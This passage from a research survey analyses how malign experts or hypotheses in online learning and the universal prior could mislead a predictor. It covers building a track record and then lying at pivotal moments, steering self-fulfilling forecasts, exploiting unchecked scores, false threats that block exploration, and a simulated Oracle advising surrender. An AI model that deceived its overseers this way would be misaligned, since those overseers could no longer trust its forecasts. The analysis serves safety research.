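Wyeth argues that opportunities for a well-timed lie must become rare. The argument assumes that pivotal moments are those with short descriptions, which are limited in number. For example, at most 1,023 moments can have a description of fewer than ten bits, however long the sequence runs. A hypothesis that predicts interference at pivotal moments therefore loses weight as they pass without incident, and the predictor should eventually learn to disregard it. Wyeth accepts that this could take many years.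 Even a rare lie could also do great harm if a single moment carries most of the stakes.

### When each decision has low stakes

Chernov and colleagues remark that a bound on total loss is "often sufficient in an online setting". Christiano's post *Low-stakes alignment* gives a condition that makes such a bound sufficient. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

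The formal version compares the system with an *aligned* model, one that acts as its users would want. Let U(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs y now and behaves like the aligned model from then on. The loss from each decision the system makes is U for the aligned model's choice minus U for the system's choice. Each decision starts from the position the last one left, so these losses sum to the total value lost over all T rounds. Regret bounds apply to per-round losses of this kind. If no decision can lose more than ρ, and the system makes k further decisions before it can learn from any given one, the aim is a total loss of order ρk√T.

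Suppose a system makes a million decisions and none can destroy more than a millionth of everything of value. With k = 1, the limit is about 0.1% of the total value, up to a constant factor. If the system makes 100 decisions before it can learn from the first, the limit is about 10%. If a single decision can destroy 1% of the total, then even with k = 1 the limit is ten times the total value, which is too large to rule out any loss. Under the low-stakes condition, a malign expert can still choose when to lie, but no single lie can do much harm.

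The condition is demanding because the loss from a decision includes all of its later effects. A decision that let a system seize resources or corrupt its own training would have an enormous loss, so the condition requires that no such decision be available. It rules out what Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* calls a catastrophe, an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The proof also requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have, although Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them.

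People can sometimes bring a decision closer to the condition by dividing it. Suppose the critical round in the 1,000-round example becomes 1,000 steps with stakes of 1,000 each, and the outcome of each step is known before the next begins. The total stakes are still a million, but the bound on harm for two experts falls from about 589,000 to about 18,600. A farmer might cut one field at a time instead of the whole farm, but a surgeon can't divide an operation this way if the first incision is the dangerous one.

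Small steps also help only if the feedback shows when a step has gone wrong. Christiano describes a world with many safeguards, where any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, that world can still get worse step by step without anyone recording a loss.

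## When predictions affect the outcomes or the feedback

Every bound so far compares the learner with experts on the outcomes that occurred. This is fair for rain, because forecasts don't change the weather. But a forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money, and advice about a neighbour can change how the neighbour behaves. The bounds still hold in these cases, because their proofs let outcomes depend on anything that has happened before. However, each expert is now scored on a sequence of events that might not have occurred if the learner had followed that expert's advice.

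### Regret against someone who reacts

Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch, and each decides every morning whether to spend an hour clearing it. The neighbour clears on the first day and after that copies whatever the learner did the day before. The learner's daily losses are:

| | Neighbour clears | Neighbour skips |
|---|---|---|
| Learner clears | 0.2 | 1 |
| Learner skips | 0 | 0.7 |

On any given day, skipping loses less than clearing, whatever the neighbour does. Suppose one expert always advises clearing and another always advises skipping, and the learner follows one of them at random according to multiplicative weights tuned for 1,000 days. By day 200, the chance that it clears is below 5%. Here are the totals for a learner that simply skips every day:

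| Expert | Loss over the days that occurred | Loss if the learner had followed it from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always clear | 999.2 | 200.0 |
| Always skip | 699.3 | 699.3 |

The learner lost 699.3, the same as the better expert in the middle column, so its ordinary regret is zero. If it had cleared from the start, the neighbour would have kept clearing too, and the learner would have lost only 200.

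*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret* to measure this difference. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with the sum of fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), which keeps the learner's past actions and changes only the current one to y. Policy regret compares it with the sum of fₜ(y, …, y), the total loss if the learner had played y all along. The learner that always skips has a policy regret of 499.3. A learner that always clears has a policy regret of zero but an ordinary regret of 200, because skipping on those same days would have lost nothing. Skipping is therefore the better choice by ordinary regret and the worse one by policy regret.

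Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret small against every adversary that reacts to its past actions. The adversary can pick out an action that the learner has a probability p of choosing first. Every action loses 0 in the first round. If the learner chose the picked action in that round, every action loses 1 in each later round, and otherwise every action loses 0. Over T rounds the learner loses p(T − 1) on average, while any other action, played from the start, would have lost nothing. With two actions, one of them has a p of at least ½, so the adversary can make the expected policy regret at least 499.5 over 1,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions lose the same amount within each round.

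A malign expert can exploit this by giving advice that does lasting damage to all experts equally. The relative weights then stay the same, and the regret bound doesn't reflect the damage. Arora and colleagues remark that a learner with low ordinary regret may be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad."

### Following one expert for longer

A guarantee is possible if the adversary has a limited memory, so that each round's losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. For the neighbour, m is 1. Arora and colleagues divide the game into turns of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The learner repeats one action throughout a turn, and a standard bandit algorithm treats the turn's average loss as the loss from a single round. With ten-day turns, clearing has an average loss of at most 0.28, even when the neighbour begins the turn by skipping. Skipping has an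 average loss of at least 0.63, so the algorithm can now learn that clearing is better.

If the standard algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the new one is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each turn, when the adversary may still be reacting to the previous turn. For a standard bandit algorithm with regret √(7Jk ln k), where k is the number of actions, the best choice of τ gives the farmer a bound of about 410 over 1,000 days, barely better than the 499.3 from always skipping. Over a million days, the bound is about 40,000, or 0.04 a day. In general, the bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T, and it is useless when an action's effects last for much of the game.

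*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) had already used longer turns for a pool that may contain every program. Its master algorithm gives control to one expert at a time, usually one with a good estimated record and sometimes one drawn at random, and the turns slowly lengthen without limit. The algorithm's average loss over the actual sequence eventually becomes no worse than that of any expert in the pool, but this can take a very long time. With the published settings, an expert first gets two rounds in a row on the 65,536th turn. The guaranteed convergence rate is t^(−1/10), so halving the bound on the excess loss takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The bound also contains a term of order 1/w²² for an expert with prior weight w, which is 10²² for a pool of ten equally weighted experts. Poland and Hutter say that the bounds seem irrelevant in practice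 except for small pools.

The phrase "over the actual sequence" also matters when the learner's choices affect later losses. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example in which one expert always prays and the other always curses. A learner that has only ever prayed loses nothing, but a single curse sends it to hell, where it incurs the maximum loss in every later round. A learner that doesn't know this and tries both experts ends up there. Poland and Hutter argue that a fair benchmark is what an expert could achieve in the learner's present situation. By that standard the learner does well, because the praying expert would also incur the maximum loss from there.

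The master algorithm reaches the true optimum when some strategy in the pool can always bring the environment back to its best state within a fixed number of steps. The neighbour example meets this condition because one day of clearing restores cooperation. When recovery is harder, the algorithm's own experiments can keep it from reaching the optimum. Poland and Hutter describe a version of the example in which a learner in hell at time t can escape by praying t times in a row, and their algorithm almost surely ends up in hell permanently. Longer turns also let a malign expert stay in control for longer without interruption.

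### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if the event's probability, once people have read the forecast, equals the number in it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the chance looks high. When the newspaper publishes p, the actual chance becomes

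p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are exactly self-fulfilling: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds two others and gives the expected log loss of each.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.435 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.469 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.364 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected log loss, although the bank is nine times as likely to fail after the higher one. Publishing about 97% gives the lowest expected loss. An expert that cares only about its score would therefore do best by causing a run, even if it has no wish to harm the bank.

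Suppose the learner publishes forecasts for a long series of such banks. A malign expert that wants runs has earned 99% of the weight on other questions, and it forecasts a 90% chance of failure for every bank. A second expert forecasts 10%, which would have been correct if the learner had published it. The learner publishes 89%, and about 89% of the banks fail. On average the second expert loses 2.5 bits more per bank than the malign one, so the malign expert's weight keeps growing. In the 170-bit example, each lie reduced the malign expert's lead, but here its harmful forecasts are accurate and increase it. An honest expert who knew what the learner was about to publish would also have to forecast about 89%.

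Policy regret doesn't solve this problem if the loss is still log loss. A learner that had published 10% from the start would have had the same expected loss per bank as one that published 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually isn't self-fulfilling and is therefore inaccurate. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. For events with two outcomes, they design scoring rules that bring the best report as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one, if the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible for three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposes rules that avoid this in a model with audits. Oesterheld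 and colleagues also show that, in their setting, no-regret learning and prediction markets lead to forecasts that are self-fulfilling or nearly so. These forecasts are accurate, but this doesn't select the 10% forecast over the 90% one. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) likewise asks whether accuracy is the right criterion for judging public prediction markets, since their prices can influence voters and donors.

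People can also create data for an expert to predict. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described such a case in reply to Demski's 2021 prospectus. A subagent inside the learner's model wants influence, and an unrelated agent in the outside world wants to manipulate the learner. Each simulates the other to work out what it will do, a kind of bargain discussed in the next section. The outside agent then produces a very specific string of bits, which the subagent predicts perfectly, and the subagent uses the weight it gains to steer the learner as the outside agent wishes. If the string has 100 bits and looks random to an honest expert, the subagent gains a lead of 100 bits. At the rate of loss in the 170-bit example, it can use that lead to tell 15 lies that each give the truth a 1% chance. Christiano's predictor, in the previous section, had to find unimportant details that only it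 could predict, but this subagent gets them from the outside agent.

Wentworth argues that the problem in such cases lies in the objective, together with the prior and the data that give it meaning. Even a perfect search for the best predictor would choose the subagent, because it predicts best. On this view, malign subagents are a sign that people haven't yet specified what they want. Demski replies that the problem can lie in both the objective and the subagents, and returns to the danger of rare, catastrophic errors.

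The bank example supports Wentworth's diagnosis, since better learning wouldn't help while the log loss is the same at 10% and 90%. But the diagnosis doesn't supply a better objective. If the loss were the number of failed banks, the learner would do best to publish a forecast of about 1%. Depositors would be better off, but the forecast would be false, because 8% of banks would then fail.

### Forecasts that nobody checks

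When people use forecasts to choose between actions, they see only the result of the action they take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which we can put in medical terms. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. A doctor asks an expert about both, chooses the one that looks better, and scores the expert's forecast for that treatment with log loss. If the expert is honest, the doctor chooses A and the expert's expected loss is 1 bit. If the expert says that A works for only 20%, the doctor chooses B and never scores the false forecast about A. The expert's expected loss then falls to 0.81 bits, because B's results are easier to predict.

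Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single expert if the doctor always picks the treatment that looks best. A malign expert can mislead the doctor without this incentive. Suppose it agrees with an honest expert about B, and the doctor uses their weighted average. If the malign expert says 20% for A, the average falls below 25% once it has more than five-sixths of the weight. If it says 0%, more than half is enough. Log loss usually penalizes extreme lies heavily, but the doctor now never tries A, so this lie is never scored. The two experts receive identical scores forever, and their weights never change.

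One remedy is to choose every action with some known probability and score the experts on what happens. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and that small probabilities require a lot of data. Hudson instead proposes using at least two experts and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An expert then gains nothing by steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment, because that raises the other experts' scores too. Hudson proves that the doctor chooses the best treatment in every equilibrium if the doctor believes the most favourable forecast for each treatment and the experts know the true probabilities and care only about their scores.

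A malign expert that cares which treatment the doctor picks violates that last assumption. Still, the doctor gets some protection by believing the most favourable forecast for each treatment. If one honest expert says 50% for A, the others can't make A look worse by giving lower forecasts. They have to exaggerate the benefits of B instead, and then the doctor tries B and scores their forecasts against the result. However, patients receive the worse treatment until the exaggerators have lost their credibility.

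### Scores that arrive late

Feedback may also arrive only after many more forecasts. Suppose the true hypothesis has 1% of the weight. The error budget is then 6.64 bits, which is enough for a single forecast that gives the actual outcome a probability of 1%. If 1,000 outcomes are pending, the weights stay fixed, and the mixture can make 1,000 such forecasts before the first score arrives, losing about 6,640 bits in total. A malign hypothesis that dominates the mixture can give false forecasts in all of those rounds, and reducing its weight later can't undo what people did based on those forecasts.

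*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies feedback delays that keep growing, as when a learner predicts the results of computations too large to run yet. Its main example is a series of fair coin flips. The learner predicts the first flip once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees each result only after making all of its predictions about that flip. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared loss of 0.25.

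A gambler that always predicts heads with certainty does worse on average than the 50% forecaster, but it is often far ahead. After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and the 50% forecaster has lost about 278. If the fourth coin came up heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, even if it was wrong about the other three. If the pool also contains a gambler that always predicts tails, no learner's average regret can go to zero, even though the pool contains a perfect forecaster. Whatever the learner predicts, it will keep falling behind one of the gamblers by at least 15% of the maximum possible loss.

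Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give up on bounding total regret. Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each prediction is made after the previous one's result is known. Under this rule, a gambler gets one scored bet per coin. If some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible forecasts on part of the sequence, EvOp's forecasts on that part converge to it, whatever the other forecasters do. But ten coins provide at most ten comparisons out of more than 1.1 billion predictions, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their bounds on the time to converge "very, very weak". The result also requires that everything the good forecaster predicts is eventually revealed, so a malign expert that lies only about questions that are never settled can continue indefinitely.

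### Threats that nobody tests

False forecasts about actions not taken are especially effective if they present those actions as irreversible. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is Hutter's idealized agent, which weights every computable environment by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards are scaled so that the total value of any course of action lies between 0 and 1.

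Leike and Hutter's construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. A second environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior, which they call *dogmatic*, gives weight ½ to ν and ε/2 to ξ. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

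1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
2. A deviation has no value in ν and a value of at most 1 in ξ, so the agent values it at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε.

With ε = 0.01, the threat has 99% of the weight, so an agent whose policy is worth 0.02 never tries an alternative that may be worth 1. The agent predicts what it sees as well as ξ does, so it has no prediction errors to learn from.

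A false hypothesis needs much less than 99 per cent of the weight to block a smaller improvement. If the current policy is worth 0.5 and the alternative would be worth 0.6, a hypothesis that predicts the alternative is fatal needs only a sixth of the weight to deter the agent. A malign hypothesis could keep that share forever without making a false prediction about anything that happens.

For pure prediction, changing the programming language behind the universal prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI, because a suitable choice of language can make it imitate any computable policy almost exactly. They mention extra exploration and optimism about untried actions as repairs. Either would expose a false threat, but in the example of prayer and cursing, where the threat is real, either would send the agent to hell. The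 agent's past observations are the same in both cases, so it can't tell from them whether the threat is real, but it could ask someone who knows.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use an approach called *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one. The hypothesis counts as true if the actual probabilities always lie within its set. Within that set, the environment may behave in any way, including reacting to the learner's past actions. For a household robot, such a hypothesis could describe the movement of objects precisely while leaving open much of what people do.

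Each hypothesis M guarantees some level of reward, namely the most that the learner can be sure of if M is true and everything M leaves open goes as badly as possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret against M is T times this guaranteed reward minus the learner's expected total reward, in the worst environment that M allows. The bound has the form

regret ≤ 2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

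β limits the total distance between the learner's forecasts and the set of any true hypothesis, and α limits the forecasts' total overestimate of the reward. Both limits hold except with probability δ. D(ε), the *decision-estimation coefficient*, measures how much reward the learner may have to give up per round because it can't distinguish hypotheses within ε of its forecasts. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T.

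The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market, in which each hypothesis bets its wealth against the market's forecast. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, β is 12.2, and over 10,000 rounds α is about 470, or 0.047 per round. Appel and Kosoy also study tasks with T episodes, each with H steps, S possible states and A possible actions. They prove a regret bound of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

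The length of a round matters here too. If a round is one day, the farmer can only guarantee a loss of at most 0.7, by skipping. If a round is ten days, a true hypothesis can guarantee an average loss of at most 0.28 for clearing every day, and the learner will approach that figure or do better. In the example of prayer and cursing, a learner in hell has no regret, because prayer earns nothing after a curse and so no true hypothesis can guarantee any reward.

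The approach would have two benefits against hostile hypotheses. First, it would protect against experts that earn weight by predicting irrelevant details. A hypothesis in this market keeps its wealth unchanged whenever the forecast lies inside its set. So if an accomplice produces 100 strange bits and a subagent predicts them all, an honest hypothesis that doesn't constrain those bits loses no wealth, whereas in a Bayesian mixture it would have fallen 100 bits behind. Second, the honest hypothesis has to describe only the parts of the world that its guarantee depends on, so it can leave out the accomplice. That requirement is much weaker than ordinary realizability.

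The regret bound also limits the effect of false threats. Suppose a malign hypothesis predicts that an action is fatal, while another hypothesis in the pool guarantees a reward of 0.6 for it. The bound applies to every true hypothesis in the pool, so if the guarantee is true and the problem is learnable, the learner's average reward must eventually reach 0.6. The learner then can't avoid the action forever if no other action gives as much reward. If the action really is fatal, the guarantee is false and the bound doesn't apply to that hypothesis.

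A malign hypothesis can still choose when to mislead. Suppose a true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to an event whatever the learner does. With β at 12.2, the learner can give such an event only a 1% chance in as many as 13 rounds. A Bayesian mixture of 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one of which describes the whole truth, can do so in at most one round.

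## Malign programs in the universal prior

With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the true one starts with an error budget of ten bits. The universal prior can be much less favourable to the truth, because it gives shorter programs more weight. If malign programs fit the same data and are shorter than the true program, they start with most of the weight. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this probably happens whenever someone uses the prior to make an important decision.

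Nobody has settled whether that is right. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a forum index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the question, the newest by Cole Wyeth from April 2025.

### How a program could come to mislead

The argument has five steps, which Mark Xu restates at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

1. A short program can describe a universe with intelligent life. The prior ignores running time, so the program can apply simple laws of physics for as long as life takes to evolve.
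2. Some inhabitants discover that their universe has a short description. They infer that programs simulating it have substantial weight in the universal prior, so their own behaviour can affect the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.
3. Some of them want this influence. They work out which places in their universe a short program would most likely read its output from. They also simulate other universes to find people who use the prior for important decisions, and they write those people's data in the places they have chosen.
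4. The program's output now matches the data, so the program keeps its weight. At a decisive moment, the inhabitants write something false.
5. Because the inhabitants write data only for people with important decisions to make, their program may need fewer bits than the true one to specify whose data it predicts.

According to Xu, step 4 does not make the program longer, because the program contains only the physics, the starting conditions and a rule for reading the output. The inhabitants themselves decide to lie after a period of predicting well, so the switch needs no extra instruction.

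Xu uses a toy programming language to show how the shortest program for a task can be an indirect one. The language requires every letter to be written ten times, except inside quotation marks, so a program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000. But it also has Python's exec command, which runs any quoted text as ordinary Python. Writing the command takes 40 letters, and the original 1,000 can follow unchanged in quotation marks. For nearly every task, the shortest program therefore uses exec. Similarly, the shortest program that produces our data might first simulate some other universe.

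Such a universe could be very simple. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output would take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Xu estimates that anyone using the prior to make an important decision will have given it at least a megabyte of data by then. The true program doesn't have to contain that megabyte either, since it can also generate the data by running simple physics, so the comparison is less damning than it looks.

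In a 2022 post, Charlie Steiner estimates that describing the Earth directly would take around 10⁵¹ bits, one for each electron. A person's senses deliver only about 10¹⁶ bits in 80 years. The shortest honest program therefore simulates our whole universe from the beginning and then specifies where to look. Malign programs also simulate a universe, so the dispute is about which kind needs fewer bits in total.

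### The anthropic update, bit by bit

In *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* (2025), Wyeth objected that simulators only add complexity to a theory of physics that already explains the data. Wei Dai, another forum contributor, replied by comparing the programs part by part. Wyeth calls the universe where people use the prior Predictoria, and the one where the simulators live Adversaria. Dai assumes for simplicity that both have the same laws of physics. The comparison below uses invented numbers of bits.

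| Part of the description | True program | Malign programs |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 | 500 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Inhabitants who attempt the scheme | – | 10 |
| Where in Adversaria to read the output | – | 10 |
| Whose data to predict | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | 700 |

The program for Adversaria doesn't have to describe the simulators or their machines, because these develop as it runs the laws forward. Dai's accounting depends on this. However, if only one such universe in a thousand contains inhabitants who try the scheme, those universes have a thousandth of the weight, which is equivalent to about ten extra bits of program length.

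The last row before the total is the *anthropic update*. Suppose there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to record a stream of data in Predictoria, from a robot's camera to a sensor inside a star. The true program needs about 200 bits to pick out the right one, because a camera that people rely on is no easier to locate than any other object. The simulators consider only streams that someone feeds into the universal prior before an important decision. If there are 2⁸⁰ such streams and the simulators divide their effort equally, each stream gets a share of 2⁻⁸⁰, which counts as 80 bits.

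If M of the N possible streams inform important decisions, the update saves log₂(N/M) bits. Here it saves 120 bits. Subtracting the 20 extra bits the malign programs need leaves them with a 100-bit advantage, so their combined weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times that of the true program.

The figures are very uncertain. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion bases its prior on a programming language in which the simulators' own universe has a short description. Simulators who concentrate on those universes save 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, concentrating on those decisions saves ten more. The constant that Leike and Hutter allow for a change of language matters little over an infinite sequence, but a constant of 30 bits could decide which programs have most of the weight here.

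Steiner explains when the update is large. If only one person in the universe ever consults the prior, M is tiny and the simulators can locate that person with very few bits. If everyone consults it equally often, M is close to N and this advantage disappears. A commenter on one of the other posts suggests making many copies of the predictor for this reason. Copies would help only if the simulators also cared about them, and simulators who want to change an important decision can ignore copies that decide nothing. Steiner likewise expects the first person to use the prior for a crucial decision to be an easy target.

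Dai also imagines Adversaria running a trillion simulations of Predictoria. If each has a program as long as the true one, together these programs have a trillion times its weight, a lead of about 40 bits. But a program needs about 40 bits to specify which of the trillion simulations to read from, so the large number doesn't create this lead. If the simulators double the number, each program becomes one bit longer on average, and their total weight stays about the same. Wyeth likewise argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that a civilization doesn't gain a factor of a trillion by running a trillion simulations instead of one. The lead depends on how many bits a program needs to point to the whole group.

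### Why the honest program doesn't get the same discount

Wyeth once thought that if the universal prior gave simulators serious weight, people should too, and that this would be sound reasoning rather than an attack. Conversations with other researchers partly changed that view. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff's method does not assume this, so it does not start out treating data from a computer's sensor as more likely than data from a dust cloud. Wyeth compares the result to a person so surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock that they conclude a thinking creator must have made them.

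An honest program might be shortened in the same way, however. Wyeth observes that intelligent life fills Adversaria, so its physics provides a short definition of intelligence. An honest program could use that definition to find decision-makers in Predictoria. It would then be only slightly longer than the malign programs, which would limit their advantage over the best honest predictor, even if the most obvious honest program was much longer.

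Christiano also considered a program that makes the anthropic update by calculation and has no inhabitants, so there is nobody to deceive us. Such a program has to contain a description of the universal prior. Christiano expects this to take many more bits than describing a simple universe in which life evolves and works out the prior on its own. A critic replies that the inhabitants face the same overhead, and that universes which organize themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as universes which produce life. The malign-to-true ratio depends heavily on who is right, and nobody has calculated it.

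### What a 100-bit budget allows

The regret bound converts that ratio into a limit on errors. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, applies the Bayesian mixture's bound to a pool of all computable predictors. For the true program in the table, the bound starts at 800 bits. Data lower the bound by eliminating programs that predict badly, but the malign programs predict as well as the true one until they deviate. With a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, the true program still has only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight, so the bound still allows about 100 bits of further error, however much data came before.

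If the true program always predicts the actual outcome with certainty, the mixture can give the actual outcome a 1% chance at most 15 times, or a one-in-a-million chance at most five times. Malign programs therefore can't mislead the learner indefinitely, but the simulators can wait as long as they like before the first lie.

A single lie can also be very long. Suppose the person in the sealed room from the first section would write a million bits of text, and the malign programs all predict the same false version. People who read the most probable continuation will then read the false text from beginning to end. If the real text later arrives, the learner's excess loss over the whole text is only about 100 bits, because the mixture had given the real text a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

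That would use up the simulators' whole lead at once, so they do better by being truthful 1% of the time. Each false message then reduces their lead by 6.64 bits, which lets them send 15 false messages of any length. Christiano expects some of them to predict honestly throughout anyway. If people act on the predicted text and never let the person finish, no real text arrives and the lie doesn't reduce the simulators' lead.

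Dai suggests that the simulators could avoid losing weight. After an intervention, they would stop the simulation and start a new one from the current state of the real Predictoria, so simulations would keep their advantage. The error budget rules out keeping this advantage forever, because the programs for all later simulations are already in the prior and have to share the weight that the malign programs had at the start. Each time an intervention fails to happen in the real world, the programs that predicted it drop out.

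The simulators therefore have to choose between a few confident predictions and many weak ones. Their lead lasts for 15 important moments if they put 99% of their remaining weight on an intervention each time, and for about 650 if they put only 10% on it. Predicting a 10% chance of some terrible event 650 times could still change many decisions.

### Could the inhabitants carry it out?

No computer in a computable universe can run the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which the predictor gives each new bit at most a 50% chance. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor, so a universal method should eventually learn it. But the predictor loses at least one bit in every round, while that program loses nothing. Therefore, no computable predictor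 can have a finite error bound against every program.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist concluded in 2024 that the simulators can't do what step 3 requires. On this view, the simulators can influence the universal prior but can't run it, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could study people who use a computable approximation instead, but they couldn't influence that approximation, for two reasons. First, the approximation would have to run the simulators' own universe as one of its programs, inside their simulation of its users. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the simulators reach the moment when someone reads their output, that moment is in their own past. Second, people who want a usable method will favour fast programs, and programs that simulate whole universes are extremely slow.

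One reply is that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a government panel can guess what will earn the government's trust without simulating it. Nostalgebraist answers that small approximations can change the whole outcome when a system contains a model of itself, so a good guess may not be enough. Steiner describes a way around the first difficulty, in which the simulators model a universe whose people have found a device that computes the prior. The simulators run this universe only until someone is about to use the device, then write out that person's data and a false continuation, so they never need to compute the device's answer.

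The second difficulty is harder to avoid in practice. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that any practical limit on running time would usually exclude our own universe from the pool, too. The regret bound would then compare the learner with the best fast predictor instead of the true program, and the pool would no longer contain malign programs that simulate whole universes. Steiner is about 85% confident that the exact prior is malign, but regards this as "mostly a curiosity", since nobody has a device that computes it.

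The inhabitants also have to guess where their program reads its output, which they can't observe because nothing the program writes affects their universe. One critic of Christiano's argument imagines a small machine with 80 separate output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. Guessing all of them correctly would take about 127 bits, more than the entire lead in the table. Christiano replies that the true program has the same problem. Very few output rules happen to record a particular camera on Earth, whose makers knew nothing about those rules. Inhabitants who deliberately produce readable signals in many places at once should match far more of them. Another objection is that life appears too late to control the simplest output locations. Xu similarly replies that the malign program only has to be simple relative to others that predict equally well.

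Even inhabitants who could do all this might not bother, since simulating other universes takes computing power they could use for something else. Xu answers that the amount needed is mostly fixed and can give them influence over many universes. Another objection is that simulators with different aims would cancel each other out. But a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may dominate a given decision. A hundred equally powerful groups could also each act with a probability of 1%, so that each would occasionally control a decision.

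Wyeth lists the remaining requirements. Adversaria must be simple, must evolve intelligent life fairly early and must have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes with which they have no causal contact, and they may have to coordinate with other groups of simulators. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, and its people or their predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria.

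Most of these requirements reduce the ratio without refuting the argument. If one candidate universe in ten meets a given requirement, the lead shrinks by 3.3 bits, so eight independent requirements of that kind would lower a 100-bit lead to about 73 bits. A requirement that no universe can meet would refute the argument. Coordination might be one, because the simulators can't compute the universal prior to see who else is trying to influence it. Wyeth also suspects that caring about other universes in this way is a philosophical mistake, although some civilizations might make it. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

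### The same trick on an oracle

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, removes the programs from the argument. In its example, humans are in a territorial dispute with an alien civilization and have a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its best prediction. They ask it whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the Oracle expects important moments like this one to occur far more often in simulations than in reality. It also infers that most simulators have values closer to the aliens', and that they would show it an approving president only if it had recommended giving in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, and the humans lose their territory.

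In this version, the simulators gain influence by running many simulations that each take little compute, whereas in Christiano's they gain it through short descriptions and may need only one simulation. Matolcsi considers the arguments otherwise equivalent. The simpler version avoids the dispute about uncomputable priors, because the simulators can live in a universe like ours and the Oracle only needs reasonable guesses about them. But it doesn't use program lengths, so it provides no ratio from which to calculate an error budget.

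Matolcsi blames the failure mainly on asking for probabilities when the humans cared about expected value. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 such moments are simulations, but the real decision affects a million times as much as any simulated one. The Oracle is right that it is probably in a simulation, but 99.9% of what is at stake depends on the one real decision, so the humans should act as if they were in reality.

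Critics reply that the Oracle can't know what its simulators want, so it has no reason to favour one answer over the other. Matolcsi argues that nearly all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them. That weakens the objection, although inferring anything more specific about their values remains speculative.

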